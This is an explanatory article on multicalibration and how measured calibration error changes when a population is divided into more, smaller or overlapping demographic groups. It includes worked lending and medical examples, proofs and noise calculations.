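# Multicalibration and calibration error across demographic groups of different number and size

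## What does it mean for predicted probabilities to be calibrated within a group?

Probability forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. The idea comes from the study of forecasts such as the chance of rain, and it also applies to software that estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis or a borrower is to repay. Scores that are right on average across a population can still be far too low for some groups within it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even a very large one whose groups overlap.

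### Scores, outcomes and true probabilities

A mortgage lender might use a model to give each applicant a score between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the applicant will repay. The outcome, known years later, is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. Assigning each person a probability for a yes-or-no outcome is called binary prediction.

Theorists add a third quantity, the true probability, written $p^*$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define it as the probability that the outcome is 1, given all the information available to the algorithm. It is therefore the best score that the available records can support. If the lender knows only age and income, then $p^*$ for a 40-year-old on a certain income is the long-run share of people of that age and income who repay. If the lender also knows the applicant's debts, $p^*$ for the same person is different.

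Nobody observes $p^*$, because each applicant repays or defaults only once and the file records a 1 or a 0. In *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, a conference tutorial, Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) connect this with the reference class problem in the philosophy of science. No two patients have exactly the same medical history and sequence of vital signs, so no repeated trial could reveal how often "this patient" develops sepsis. They doubt that individual probabilities are even coherent. But anyone with the records can compute averages over many people. Calibration is a test on such averages, and $p^*$ itself would pass it.

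### The calibration gap and its average

Write $p(x)$ for the score of a person with recorded attributes $x$, and $y$ for the outcome. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every score $v$ that it gives to anyone,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v] = v.$$

The left side is the outcome rate among people who score $v$. The calibration gap at $v$ is that rate minus $v$, so a gap of +0.10 means that people repay ten percentage points more often than their scores imply. Real predictors always have some gaps, and the most popular summary of them is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define it as the average size of the gap over the population:

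$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x)] - p(x)\,\bigr|.$$

A model may rarely give two people exactly the same score, so analysts group nearby scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with its outcome rate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of language models as forecasters, describes the usual way to combine these gaps, which is to weight the absolute gap in each bin by the share of people in that bin and add the results. Ten bins are common, but three are enough to show the arithmetic, here for 1,000 invented applicants.

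| Scores in the bin | Applicants | Average score | Repaid | Outcome rate | Gap | Share times size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 200 | 0.20 | 60 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 300 | 0.50 | 138 | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.012 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 500 | 0.85 | 435 | 0.87 | +0.02 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.042, so the scores are off by 4.2 percentage points on average. A cruder check, comparing the 615 repayments the scores imply with the 633 that occurred, shows a difference of only 1.8 points, because the overestimate in the middle bin cancels part of the underestimates on either side. ECE prevents this by taking the absolute value of each gap before averaging. Errors can still cancel within a bin, for example if it covers both scores near 0.4 that are too high and scores near 0.6 that are too low.

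### Why calibration is not accuracy

Suppose the lender discards the model and gives all 1,000 applicants a score of 0.633. Exactly 63.3% of them repaid, so the ECE is zero, but the scores don't help the lender decide whom to lend to. Gopalan and Hu point out that, in general, a predictor that always outputs the average outcome is perfectly calibrated, as is the ideal predictor $p^*$, so calibration alone cannot distinguish between them.

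Accuracy is usually measured separately, by squared error (also called the Brier score), which is the average of $(p(x) - y)^2$. In a population where half the people have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, the base rate is 0.6.

| Predictor | Score where $p^*$ is 0.9 | Score where $p^*$ is 0.3 | ECE | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.150 |
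| Base rate for everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Timid scores | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.2225 |

The timid scores are badly miscalibrated, but they have a smaller squared error than the base rate because they differ between the two halves. Roth proves in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook, that replacing every score with the outcome rate among people who have that score reduces the calibration error to zero and the squared error by exactly the average squared gap between score and outcome rate. For the timid scores, this reduces the squared error by 0.0725, from 0.2225 to 0.150, which is also the squared error of the true probabilities. The base-rate predictor is already calibrated, so the same procedure leaves its squared error at 0.240.

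Calibration is still useful because it lets a decision maker take scores at face value. Suppose the lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so that lending breaks even at a repayment chance of 0.8. With calibrated scores, "approve at 0.8 or above" is the best rule among those that use only the score, and the lender can know this without knowing $p^*$ for anybody. Collina and colleagues prove an approximate version for payoffs between 0 and 1. If the ECE is at most $\epsilon$, acting on the scores as if they were true earns within $2\epsilon$ of the best rule based on the score alone.

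The theorem applies only to lenders who decide based on the score alone. A lender who also sees the applicant's age or sex might do better with a rule that uses it. Applicants are also affected if scores for people like them are too low.

### Groups that divide the population and groups that overlap

Predicted probabilities are calibrated within a group if, among the group's members who score $v$, the outcome rate is $v$. Collina and colleagues use sepsis to show how this differs from calibration overall. In their example, half of all patients develop sepsis, but the rate is 80% among women and 20% among men. Giving every patient a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 30 percentage points within each sex.

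Even within a group, a predictor can be calibrated by giving every member the group's base rate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a disadvantaged community whose members, on average, are unlikely to repay a mortgage. A lender seeking profit focuses its modelling on everyone else and gives every member of the community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly calibrated there, but the members who would have repaid get no loan. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose requiring calibration on more groups. If the creditworthy members can be identified from the records and are counted as a group of their own, the uniform low score is not calibrated for that group.

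It matters whether the groups overlap. Age bands divide a population so that everyone is in exactly one band, and the group shares (the fraction of the population in each) add up to 1. Women, people over 60, and women over 60 are overlapping groups. A woman of 65 belongs to all three and a man of 30 to none, so the shares need not add up to 1. Changing the predictions for one group can also affect calibration in the others. If a lender raises the scores of women over 60, this changes the calibration of scores for women and for people over 60. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) uses 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset, including "Seniors" and "Black Women".

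Any collection of overlapping groups can be divided into non-overlapping pieces by sorting people according to exactly which groups they are in. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that $k$ groups give at most $2^k$ such pieces. Women, people over 60 and women over 60 give only four non-empty pieces, fewer than the maximum of eight, because membership in the first two groups determines membership in the third.

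The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Two sexes, six ethnic categories, five age bands and four income bands give 2 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 240 groups, which don't overlap and contain on average about 0.4% of the population each. An auditor will probably also care about coarser groups, such as all women or everyone in the lowest income band. If any attribute can be left unspecified, there are 3 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 630 groups, including the whole population, and each person belongs to 16 of them.

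### Two ways to weight a group's error

With this many groups of such different sizes, "the calibration error of a group" has two meanings, and the literature uses both.

The per-member group error is the group's ECE computed only among its own members. The population-weighted group error is that number multiplied by the group's share of the population. If a group makes up 1% of the population and its scores are off by 30 percentage points on average, its per-member error is 0.30 and its population-weighted error is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. A group that makes up half the population and whose scores are off by one percentage point on average has a population-weighted error of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so it would rank as worse by that measure.

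Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. Because those patients are a small fraction of the data, the miscalibration barely affects the overall error, but nobody should rely on the predictor for these patients' care.

Under the population weighting, a small enough group cannot exceed the error limit. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses this weighting and notes that a group with a share below $\gamma$ always has an error of at most $\gamma$, because no score can be off by more than 1. A population-weighted tolerance of 0.01 therefore places no constraint on the error in any group that makes up less than 1% of the population. Roth's notes also allow larger errors in smaller groups. They measure error as the average squared gap across a group's members, but set the limit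 at $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of the population. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, a group that is half the population may have typical gaps of about 4 percentage points, and a group that is 1% may have typical gaps of about 32.

Errors in very small groups are hard to measure, and weighting each group's error by its share of the population avoids the need to measure them precisely. Hansen and colleagues instead report the largest per-member error in the collection, arguing that a weighted mean over groups of varying size and overlap raises its own fairness concerns. The per-member error describes what a member of the group faces. The largest error in a collection is called worst-group error whether or not it is weighted, so a worst-group error of 0.01 can mean well-calibrated scores for every group or, under population weighting, badly miscalibrated scores for one person in a hundred.

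### Error in the population and error in a sample

The definitions so far average over the whole population the predictor might ever score, but an analyst has only a finite sample. As *V-ECE* (2026) stresses, the outcome rate at a given score is never observed, so the analyst has to estimate it, traditionally by binning. The resulting measured error can be higher or lower than the population error.

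Measured calibration error can be higher than the true error. Suppose ten applicants each have a true repayment probability of 0.7 and receive a score of 0.7. The population gap is zero, but exactly seven of the ten will repay only about 27% of the time, and otherwise the analyst will measure a gap. This is sampling noise, the part of a measured gap that exists only because the analyst saw finitely many outcomes. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so the noise does not cancel across bins. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) gives an extreme example in which $n$ people have true probabilities $1/n$, $2/n$ and so on up to 1, and each is scored exactly right. No two people share a score, so without bins, each person's single outcome of 0 or 1 is treated as the outcome rate for their score. The measured error is then about one third however large $n$ is.

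Binning and more data solve this problem for a population as a whole. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports that the binned estimate converges to the true calibration error as the number of bins and the sample size grow, if the outcome rate varies smoothly with the score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' definition has a similar condition: checking scores against outcomes is equivalent to checking them against $p^*$ only if enough people share each score. A group with forty members in the sample, spread over ten bins, averages four people per bin, which is far too few to meet this condition.

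The measured error can also be too low. If a lender sets each score to the outcome rate in its own past records, the ECE on those records will be zero, even if the scores are miscalibrated for new applicants. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* therefore judges a predictor by its population error. Also for this reason, Roth runs each algorithm on a sample and then has to prove that the guarantee holds for people outside it.

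## How does true calibration error change when a population is split into more groups?

Splitting a population into more groups often raises the calibration error that an auditor reports, even though the scores and outcomes stay the same. Sampling noise accounts for some of the increase. To isolate the rest, this section assumes the auditor knows every outcome rate exactly.

Suppose a population is split equally between groups A and B, and each group is half young and half old, which gives four cells of equal size. A model gives everyone a score of 0.3.

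| Cell | Share of population | True rate | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-young | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| A-old | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B-young | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| B-old | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The outcome rate in the whole population is the average of the four rates, 0.3. This equals the score, so the overall ECE is 0. The rate is 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so each group has a per-member error of 0.1. The two errors have opposite signs, so they cancel in the whole population.

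Splitting A and B by age leaves A's average error at 0.1 but raises B's from 0.1 to 0.2. The gaps in A's two cells are −0.2 and 0, so no gaps of opposite sign had cancelled before the split. The gaps in B's cells are −0.1 and +0.3, which had partly cancelled to leave a net gap of +0.1. The average error over all four cells is therefore 0.15, up from 0.1, and the worst cell, B-old, has an error of 0.3.

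Subgroups can have much larger errors that cancel out in the average for the whole group. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6 that covers two equally sized subgroups, one where everybody has cancer and one where only 20% do. The score is wrong by 0.4 for both.

In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) test a model that predicted whether each of 134,094 Californian households in a survey had a tablet computer. They measured calibration error as the largest total gap over any range of scores, rather than as ECE. After recalibration, the error for the whole population was 0.0037, less than the roughly 0.0045 that noise alone would produce on average if the model were perfectly calibrated. They then searched subpopulations defined by attributes such as county and household size,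 with a weighting that allows for noise, and the worst result was 0.0174. That is about six times the standard deviation of the noise in that subpopulation, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Why splitting never lowers the average error

Divide a group $G$ into non-overlapping parts. Let $w_i$ be the fraction of $G$'s members who are in part $i$, $q_i(v)$ the fraction of that part's members who score $v$, and $d_i(v)$ the calibration gap among them. The per-member error of part $i$ is

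$$e_i = \sum_v q_i(v)\,|d_i(v)|.$$

Calculating the error of the undivided group means pooling everyone who scores $v$, whichever part they are in, before taking the absolute value:

$$e(G) = \sum_v \Bigl|\sum_i w_i\, q_i(v)\, d_i(v)\Bigr|.$$

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Hence

$$e(G) \;\le\; \sum_v \sum_i w_i\, q_i(v)\,|d_i(v)| \;=\; \sum_i w_i\, e_i.$$

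The right-hand side is the size-weighted average of the parts' per-member errors. The largest of these errors is at least as large as their average, so at least one part has an error of $e(G)$ or more. The same holds for every group, so splitting groups never lowers the size-weighted average per-member error or the largest per-member error.

The average stays the same only if no two parts have gaps of opposite sign at the same score. Group A meets this condition and group B does not.

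The proof also works for bins if $v$ is replaced by the bin's average score. Widening the bins has the same effect as merging groups, because it pools people whose gaps may differ in sign. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning never increases the calibration error, and they construct cases in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but found with finer bins that it was at least twice that.

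Splitting a group can show differences in calibration without changing the average absolute error. When A is split by age, its average absolute gap stays at 0.1, even though one cell is off by 0.2 and the other is exactly right. The average squared gap doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02. This average increases whenever a split separates people who have the same score but different outcome rates, even if all the gaps have the same sign.

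Perez-Lebel and colleagues use this to divide up the error that calibration misses. They define the grouping loss as how much the true probabilities vary around the outcome rate among people with the same score. For squared error, this loss is a variance, and any division into groups splits it into a part between groups and a part within them. In the four-cell population, the variance of the true rates is 0.035. Dividing people into A and B captures 0.010 of this between the groups and leaves 0.025 within them, whereas dividing them into young and old captures 0.0225. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) uses the corresponding rule for squared error, which is that refining a partition cannot decrease the variance it captures.

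An auditor can estimate the variance between groups from outcomes, but not the variance within them, because that depends on $p^*$. The variance between groups is therefore a lower bound on the total. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used such bounds to find grouping loss in widely used image and language models, notably on data that differed from the training data.

### Calibration in the parts and in the whole

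If a predictor is exactly calibrated in every part, it is also calibrated in the whole, because every $e_i$ is zero and so $e(G)$ is too. Similarly, if no part has a per-member error above 0.02, neither does the whole. Calibration in the whole does not imply calibration in the parts, since the model in the four-cell population is perfectly calibrated overall but not in A or B.

Calibration in A, in B, among the young and among the old does not guarantee calibration in the four cells. Suppose the true rates were 0.4 for A-young and B-old and 0.2 for A-old and B-young. All four larger groups would have an outcome rate of 0.3, matching the score, but every cell would be off by 0.1. Separate audits by group and by age would not reveal the error. Such errors matter in practice because, as *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) notes, performance can be particularly low in subgroups defined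 by several variables together, such as race and gender.

Calibration in overlapping groups does not guarantee calibration in their union. For example, equal numbers of younger women, older women and older men could all have the same score, with calibration gaps of +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 respectively. The gaps cancel among women and among older people, but the union has a net gap of about +0.03 because the older women count in both groups but only once in the union.

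An analyst must cut overlapping groups into non-overlapping cells before applying the splitting rule. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) does this for predictions made one after another by running a separate calibration algorithm in each cell. It then uses the triangle inequality to show that a group's total error is at most the sum of the errors in its cells. This works well only for a small, fixed number of groups, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of groups.

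### When the worst population-weighted error falls

The splitting rule does not protect the worst population-weighted error, because splitting a group gives each part a smaller share of the population.

Suppose an auditor divides each of the four cells by five income bands and ten regions, which gives 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 groups. For simplicity, assume that all 200 are the same size and that the true rates depend only on the original cell.

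| Division | Groups | Average per-member error | Worst per-member error | Worst population-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Young and old | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Four cells | 4 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Cells by income and region | 200 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.0015 |

Splitting 4 groups into 200 divides the worst population-weighted error by 50, although every person's score is as wrong as before. A group's population-weighted error is at most the sum of its parts' errors, so the worst of $k$ parts has at least $1/k$ of the original error. The example reaches this limit because each original group's error is spread evenly over its 50 parts. The sum of the population-weighted errors stays at 0.15, since for non-overlapping groups it equals the size-weighted average of the per-member errors, which doesn't change.

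Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, report both kinds of worst-group error for this reason. Their unnormalised measure is the largest error in any combination of a group and a score bin, multiplied by that combination's share of the population. Because it is calculated from one bin at a time, narrower bins can also lower it.

An auditor can prevent the fall by keeping the large groups on the list when adding their subgroups. Adding groups to a list cannot lower its worst error, whichever weighting the auditor uses. In the example, the worst population-weighted error would still be 0.075 for a list containing A, B, the young, the old, the four cells and the 200 small groups.

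### The limit of ever finer groups

If an auditor keeps splitting, each group eventually contains only people whose records are identical. A predictor that works from those records must give them all the same score, $p(x)$, and their outcome rate is $p^*(x)$ by definition. There is then only one gap in each group, $p^*(x) - p(x)$, and calibration in every group means predicting $p^*$ itself. The average error reaches its maximum,

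$$\mathbb{E}\,|p^*(x) - p(x)|,$$

and no further division based on the same records can increase it. If the people in each of the four cells have identical records, this maximum is 0.15, and splitting by group and age has already reached it.

Medical statisticians call calibration at this level strong calibration. It implies ordinary calibration, which *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* calls moderate calibration. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), strong calibration is unachievable in practice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also reject a requirement to protect every subpopulation, because it would essentially demand perfect predictions, which no algorithm can learn from a small sample. In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman describes multicalibration as a way to interpolate between strong calibration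 and calibration only in aggregate.

Multicalibration can sometimes force a predictor close to the true probabilities $p^*$ with far fewer groups than there are kinds of people. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a population with $m$ kinds of people and a collection of overlapping groups whose number grows only as a power of $\log m$. There, a predictor's average distance from $p^*$ is at most its multicalibration error times a factor of order $\log m$. The construction relies on true probabilities that rise steadily from one kind of person to the next, so it does not show that a few groups are enough in general.

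The maximum depends on what the records contain, because $p^*$ does. Suppose the lender starts to record debts, and A-old turns out to consist of equal halves with repayment rates of 0.1 and 0.5. A-old had no error before, but now each half is off by 0.2. The average error in the population rises from 0.15 to 0.20, although the applicants and their scores are the same.

An auditor who could define groups by the outcomes could raise the error further. The 30% of people with an outcome of 1 would have a gap of 0.7 and the other 70% a gap of −0.3, for an average error of 0.42. But even $p^*$ would fail this test unless every true probability were 0 or 1. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then picks a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked their potential, or they may have been lucky. To tell these apart, they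 require calibration only on groups that an algorithm could have identified efficiently from the data available in advance.

### Comparing a report on 4 groups with one on 200

Suppose two reports cover the same model and population, one with 4 groups and the other with 200, and each of the 200 groups lies inside one of the 4. The average and worst per-member errors in the 200-group report must then be at least as large as those in the 4-group report, so higher figures do not mean that the model has become worse. If either figure is lower, something else differs between the reports, such as the bins or the weighting.

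Omitting small groups can also lower the figure. The per-member formula that Futami and Ishida use excludes groups below a minimum share of the population. A minimum of 1% would exclude all 200 groups in the example, since each makes up 0.5%.

None of this applies if the 200 groups cut across the 4 instead of subdividing them. Suppose an auditor divides the four-cell population by month of birth, and each month contains the same mix of cells. All twelve groups then have an error of zero, although dividing the population into A and B gives an error of 0.1.

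Measuring two models on different divisions of the population can reverse their ranking. Suppose a second model gives young people a score of 0.15 and old people a score of 0.45. Its error is 0.10 in both A and B, the same as the first model's, but its worst error over the four cells is 0.15, half the first model's 0.30. The first model would still look better if one report gave its worst error over A and B, 0.10, and another gave the second model's worst error over the four cells, 0.15.

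## How much of the measured error in small groups is noise?

In practice, auditors estimate outcome rates from a limited number of outcomes. Dividing these among more groups leaves fewer in each, which increases the sampling noise. The size of this effect is clearest for a perfectly calibrated predictor, because all of its measured error is noise.

### Noise in a single group

Suppose an auditor sorts the $n$ members of a group into $B$ bins, with $n/B$ people in each. If everyone in a bin has a true probability of $p$ and a score of exactly $p$, the bin's outcome rate still varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of

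$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n/B}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{n}}.$$

Outcome rates are approximately normally distributed. The average absolute value of a normal error centred on zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The bins all have equal weight, so the expected measured ECE is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{n}}.$$

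The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 for a score of 0.2 or 0.8, and it averages about that for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ten bins, the formula becomes 0.80 × 0.4 × √10 / √n, which is almost exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$. The table shows this value for 100,000 people split into groups of equal size.

| Groups | People per group | People per bin | True ECE | Expected measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
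| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.101 |

For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the average measured per-member error should therefore rise tenfold, to ten percentage points, when an auditor moves from 10 groups to 1,000.

*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) derives a version of this formula that allows bins of different sizes. It cites a rule of thumb that the normal approximation is reliable if the expected number of each outcome is at least five in every bin. Bins of ten people with a score of 0.2 break this rule, because the expected number of positive outcomes is only two, but the exact binomial calculation for the last row gives 0.097, close to the formula's 0.101. The approximation is worse for extreme scores. In bins of ten people who all score 0.05, the exact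 noise is 0.060 and the formula gives 0.055.

The noise depends on the number of people per bin, so a large group with too many bins has the same problem as a small group. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, prove that binned calibration error can have a "noise floor". If an analyst keeps narrowing the bins as the sample grows, so that the number of people in each stays bounded, the expected measured error of a perfectly calibrated predictor never falls below a fixed positive number.

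*Mixed neural posterior estimation* reports a measured ECE of 0.025 with 5 bins and 0.059 with 50 bins on the same 1,000 simulated cases from a model of a queue. Noise accounts for the whole increase, since the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model through noise alone rose from 0.019 to 0.056 over the same range. At every number of bins tried, the measured ECE stayed within the range that chance alone would produce 95% of the time.

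Using fewer bins reduces the noise, but it also pools people whose gaps may cancel. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) analyse this trade-off for any predictor, calibrated or not. They prove that the measured ECE is on average at least as large as the true binned error. With bins of equal width, the expected difference between the two is at most $\sqrt{2B\ln 2/n}$. For ten bins this is $3.7/\sqrt{n}$, nearly four times the noise in the table, because the bound must hold for every possible distribution of scores.

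If the outcome rate varies smoothly with the score, the bound on the total error is smallest when the number of bins grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$. By this rule, an analyst who uses 10 bins for a group of 10,000 would use about 2 for a group of 100. With 2 bins, the expected noise in the smaller group is still 0.045, more than four times the noise in the larger group with 10 bins.

### Noise and real miscalibration do not add up

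It would be convenient if the measured error were simply the true error plus the noise, since an auditor could then subtract the noise. But noise can make a real gap look smaller as well as larger. If a bin has a true gap of $d$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected size of the measured gap is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2} + |d|\left(1 - 2\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|d|}{\sigma}\right)\right),$$

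where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With ten bins and the same noise as before, the expected measured ECE is as follows.

| True gap in every bin | Group of 10,000 | Group of 1,000 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.101 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.109 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.131 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.206 |

In a group of 100, noise alone produces an expected measured error of 0.101, and a true error of 0.05 raises that by only 0.008. An auditor who subtracted the expected noise would conclude that the group was almost perfectly calibrated. In the same group, a true error of 0.20 gives a measurement close to 0.20, so subtracting the noise would remove about half of the true error. Metrics and tests that adjust for noise therefore need a better method than subtracting it from the ECE.

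Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove that, to a close approximation, the expected measured ECE falls as the sample grows, and falls fastest when the true error is small. This can distort comparisons between models, because noise inflates the measured ECE more for a model with a small true error than for one with a large true error, making the measured difference smaller than the real one.

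Roelofs, Cain and colleagues had documented the same pattern for the image classifiers of the time in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022). They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose scores were distributed like those of ResNet-110, a 2016 classifier, on a standard set of small photographs. They repeated the simulation a million times with 200 images and the usual 15 bins, and the measured errors were systematically well above zero.

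They then checked whether this bias affected practical choices. For ten real classifiers, they compared which of three recalibration methods looked best under the ordinary binned error and under their best estimate of the true calibration error. The two measures agreed for only three of the ten classifiers. A less biased measure that they proposed agreed with the best estimate for seven.

Roelofs and colleagues also found less bias when bins held equal numbers of images than when bins had equal width. The classifiers' scores clustered near 1, so equal-width bins left few images in the lower part of the range. *Mixed neural posterior estimation* instead reports more noise in equally filled bins for its own model. The two works differ in how scores are distributed and in whether gaps are squared, so neither type of bin is less noisy in general.

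The share of measured error that is noise therefore depends on the true error as well as on group size. In the earlier four-cell population, where everyone has a score of 0.3, the average true error over 200 small groups is 0.15. If the auditor has outcomes for 100,000 people, or 500 per group, the expected measured average is 0.154. With 2,000 people, or 10 per group, it is 0.19, so noise adds about a quarter to the true figure. The noise is this small partly because everyone has the same score, so each group occupies only one bin.

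### The worst of many groups

Reports often single out the worst group, and the largest of many noisy figures tends to be much larger than a typical one. To calculate how much larger, it helps to drop the bins and compare each group's average score with its outcome rate. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, this measured gap has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

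Let $g_1, \dots, g_K$ be the measured gaps in $K$ groups of the same size, and treat each as normally distributed. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max_k|g_k|} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\max_k|g_k|} \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda g_k}+\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\lambda g_k}\right) \;=\; 2K\,e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the exponential function is convex. The next replaces the largest of $2K$ positive terms with their sum, and the last uses a standard formula for normal variables. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

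$$\mathbb{E}\max_k|g_k| \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda s^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln 2K}/s$, so the expected largest gap is at most

$$s\,\sqrt{2\ln 2K}.$$

The next table applies this to the same three ways of splitting 100,000 people. For comparison, the last column gives the value that the largest gap would exceed half the time.

| Groups | People per group | $s$ | $\sqrt{2\ln 2K}$ | Bound on expected largest gap | Median largest gap |
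|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 2.45 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 3.26 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.040 | 3.90 | 0.156 | 0.136 |

With 1,000 groups of 100, an auditor should expect to find at least one group whose outcome rate differs from its average score by 13 or 14 percentage points, even if every score is right. The largest ECE among the groups would be higher, roughly 0.19 with ten bins, because binning adds noise in every group.

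The bound rises about sixteenfold from the first row to the last, mostly because the groups shrink. The standard deviation $s$ rises tenfold, while the factor that depends on the number of groups rises only from 2.45 to 3.90. Shrinking 10 groups from 10,000 people each to 100 raises the bound from 0.010 to 0.098. Increasing the number of groups from 10 to 1,000, with 100 people still in each, then raises it to 0.156, and even a million groups of that size would raise it only to 0.215.

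These figures are for per-member errors. For population-weighted errors, the three bounds are about 0.001, 0.0004 and 0.00016, so splitting the population lowers both the true worst-group error and the noise in its measurement.

### Overlapping and unequal groups

The bound also holds for overlapping groups, because the proof adds up expected values and does not require the groups to be independent. Overlap usually makes the actual largest gap smaller than it would be for the same number of separate groups. For example, women over 60 also belong to the group of all women, so an unusual run of outcomes among them moves both groups' measured gaps in the same direction. If two groups have exactly the same members, the second adds nothing to the worst-group error.

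Overlapping groups can also be numerous without being small. A population of 100,000 can be divided into only ten non-overlapping groups of 10,000, but an auditor could define 1,000 overlapping groups of that size. The bound for them is 0.016, about a tenth of the bound for 1,000 non-overlapping groups. A large number of groups therefore doesn't by itself imply high noise, and the auditor also needs to know how many people are in each group.

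When groups differ in size, the smallest ones produce most of the extreme results. Suppose 100,000 people fall into nine groups of 11,100 and one of 100, and the auditor uses ten bins. Each large group has an expected measured ECE of about 0.0095, and the small one has about 0.10. The size-weighted average over all ten groups is 0.0096, slightly less than the 0.010 for ten equal groups, but the unweighted average is 0.019. The worst-group error is about 0.10, compared with about 0.014 for equal groups.

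This makes it risky to compare attributes that divide people differently. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, such as the gap between the best and worst groups and the variance across groups. It studies metrics like accuracy and the false positive rate rather than calibration, but the same arithmetic applies because these are also proportions estimated from a limited number of people. Its result is about the six measures and does not depend on any particular model.

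One simulation divided 5,000 people equally into between 5 and 150 groups. The groups' true performance levels were evenly spaced between a lower limit, which varied across set-ups, and 0.9. Over 1,000 repetitions of each set-up, all six measures of disparity overestimated the true differences on average, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. An analyst would therefore expect larger measured disparities for an attribute with 100 categories than for one with 10, even if the model performed equally well for everyone.

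Lum and colleagues show that the expected measured variance across groups is exactly the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' results. If every group has a true accuracy of 0.8, all of the measured variance is noise. Its expected value is 0.00032 for 5,000 people in 10 equal groups and 0.0032 for the same people in 100 equal groups. These correspond to typical differences from the mean of about 1.8 and 5.7 percentage points.

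Lum and colleagues add that the number of groups may not predict the bias if the group sizes are uneven. An attribute with a few categories, one of them tiny, can have a larger bias than one with many categories of similar size. The example with nine large groups and one small group shows how this can happen.

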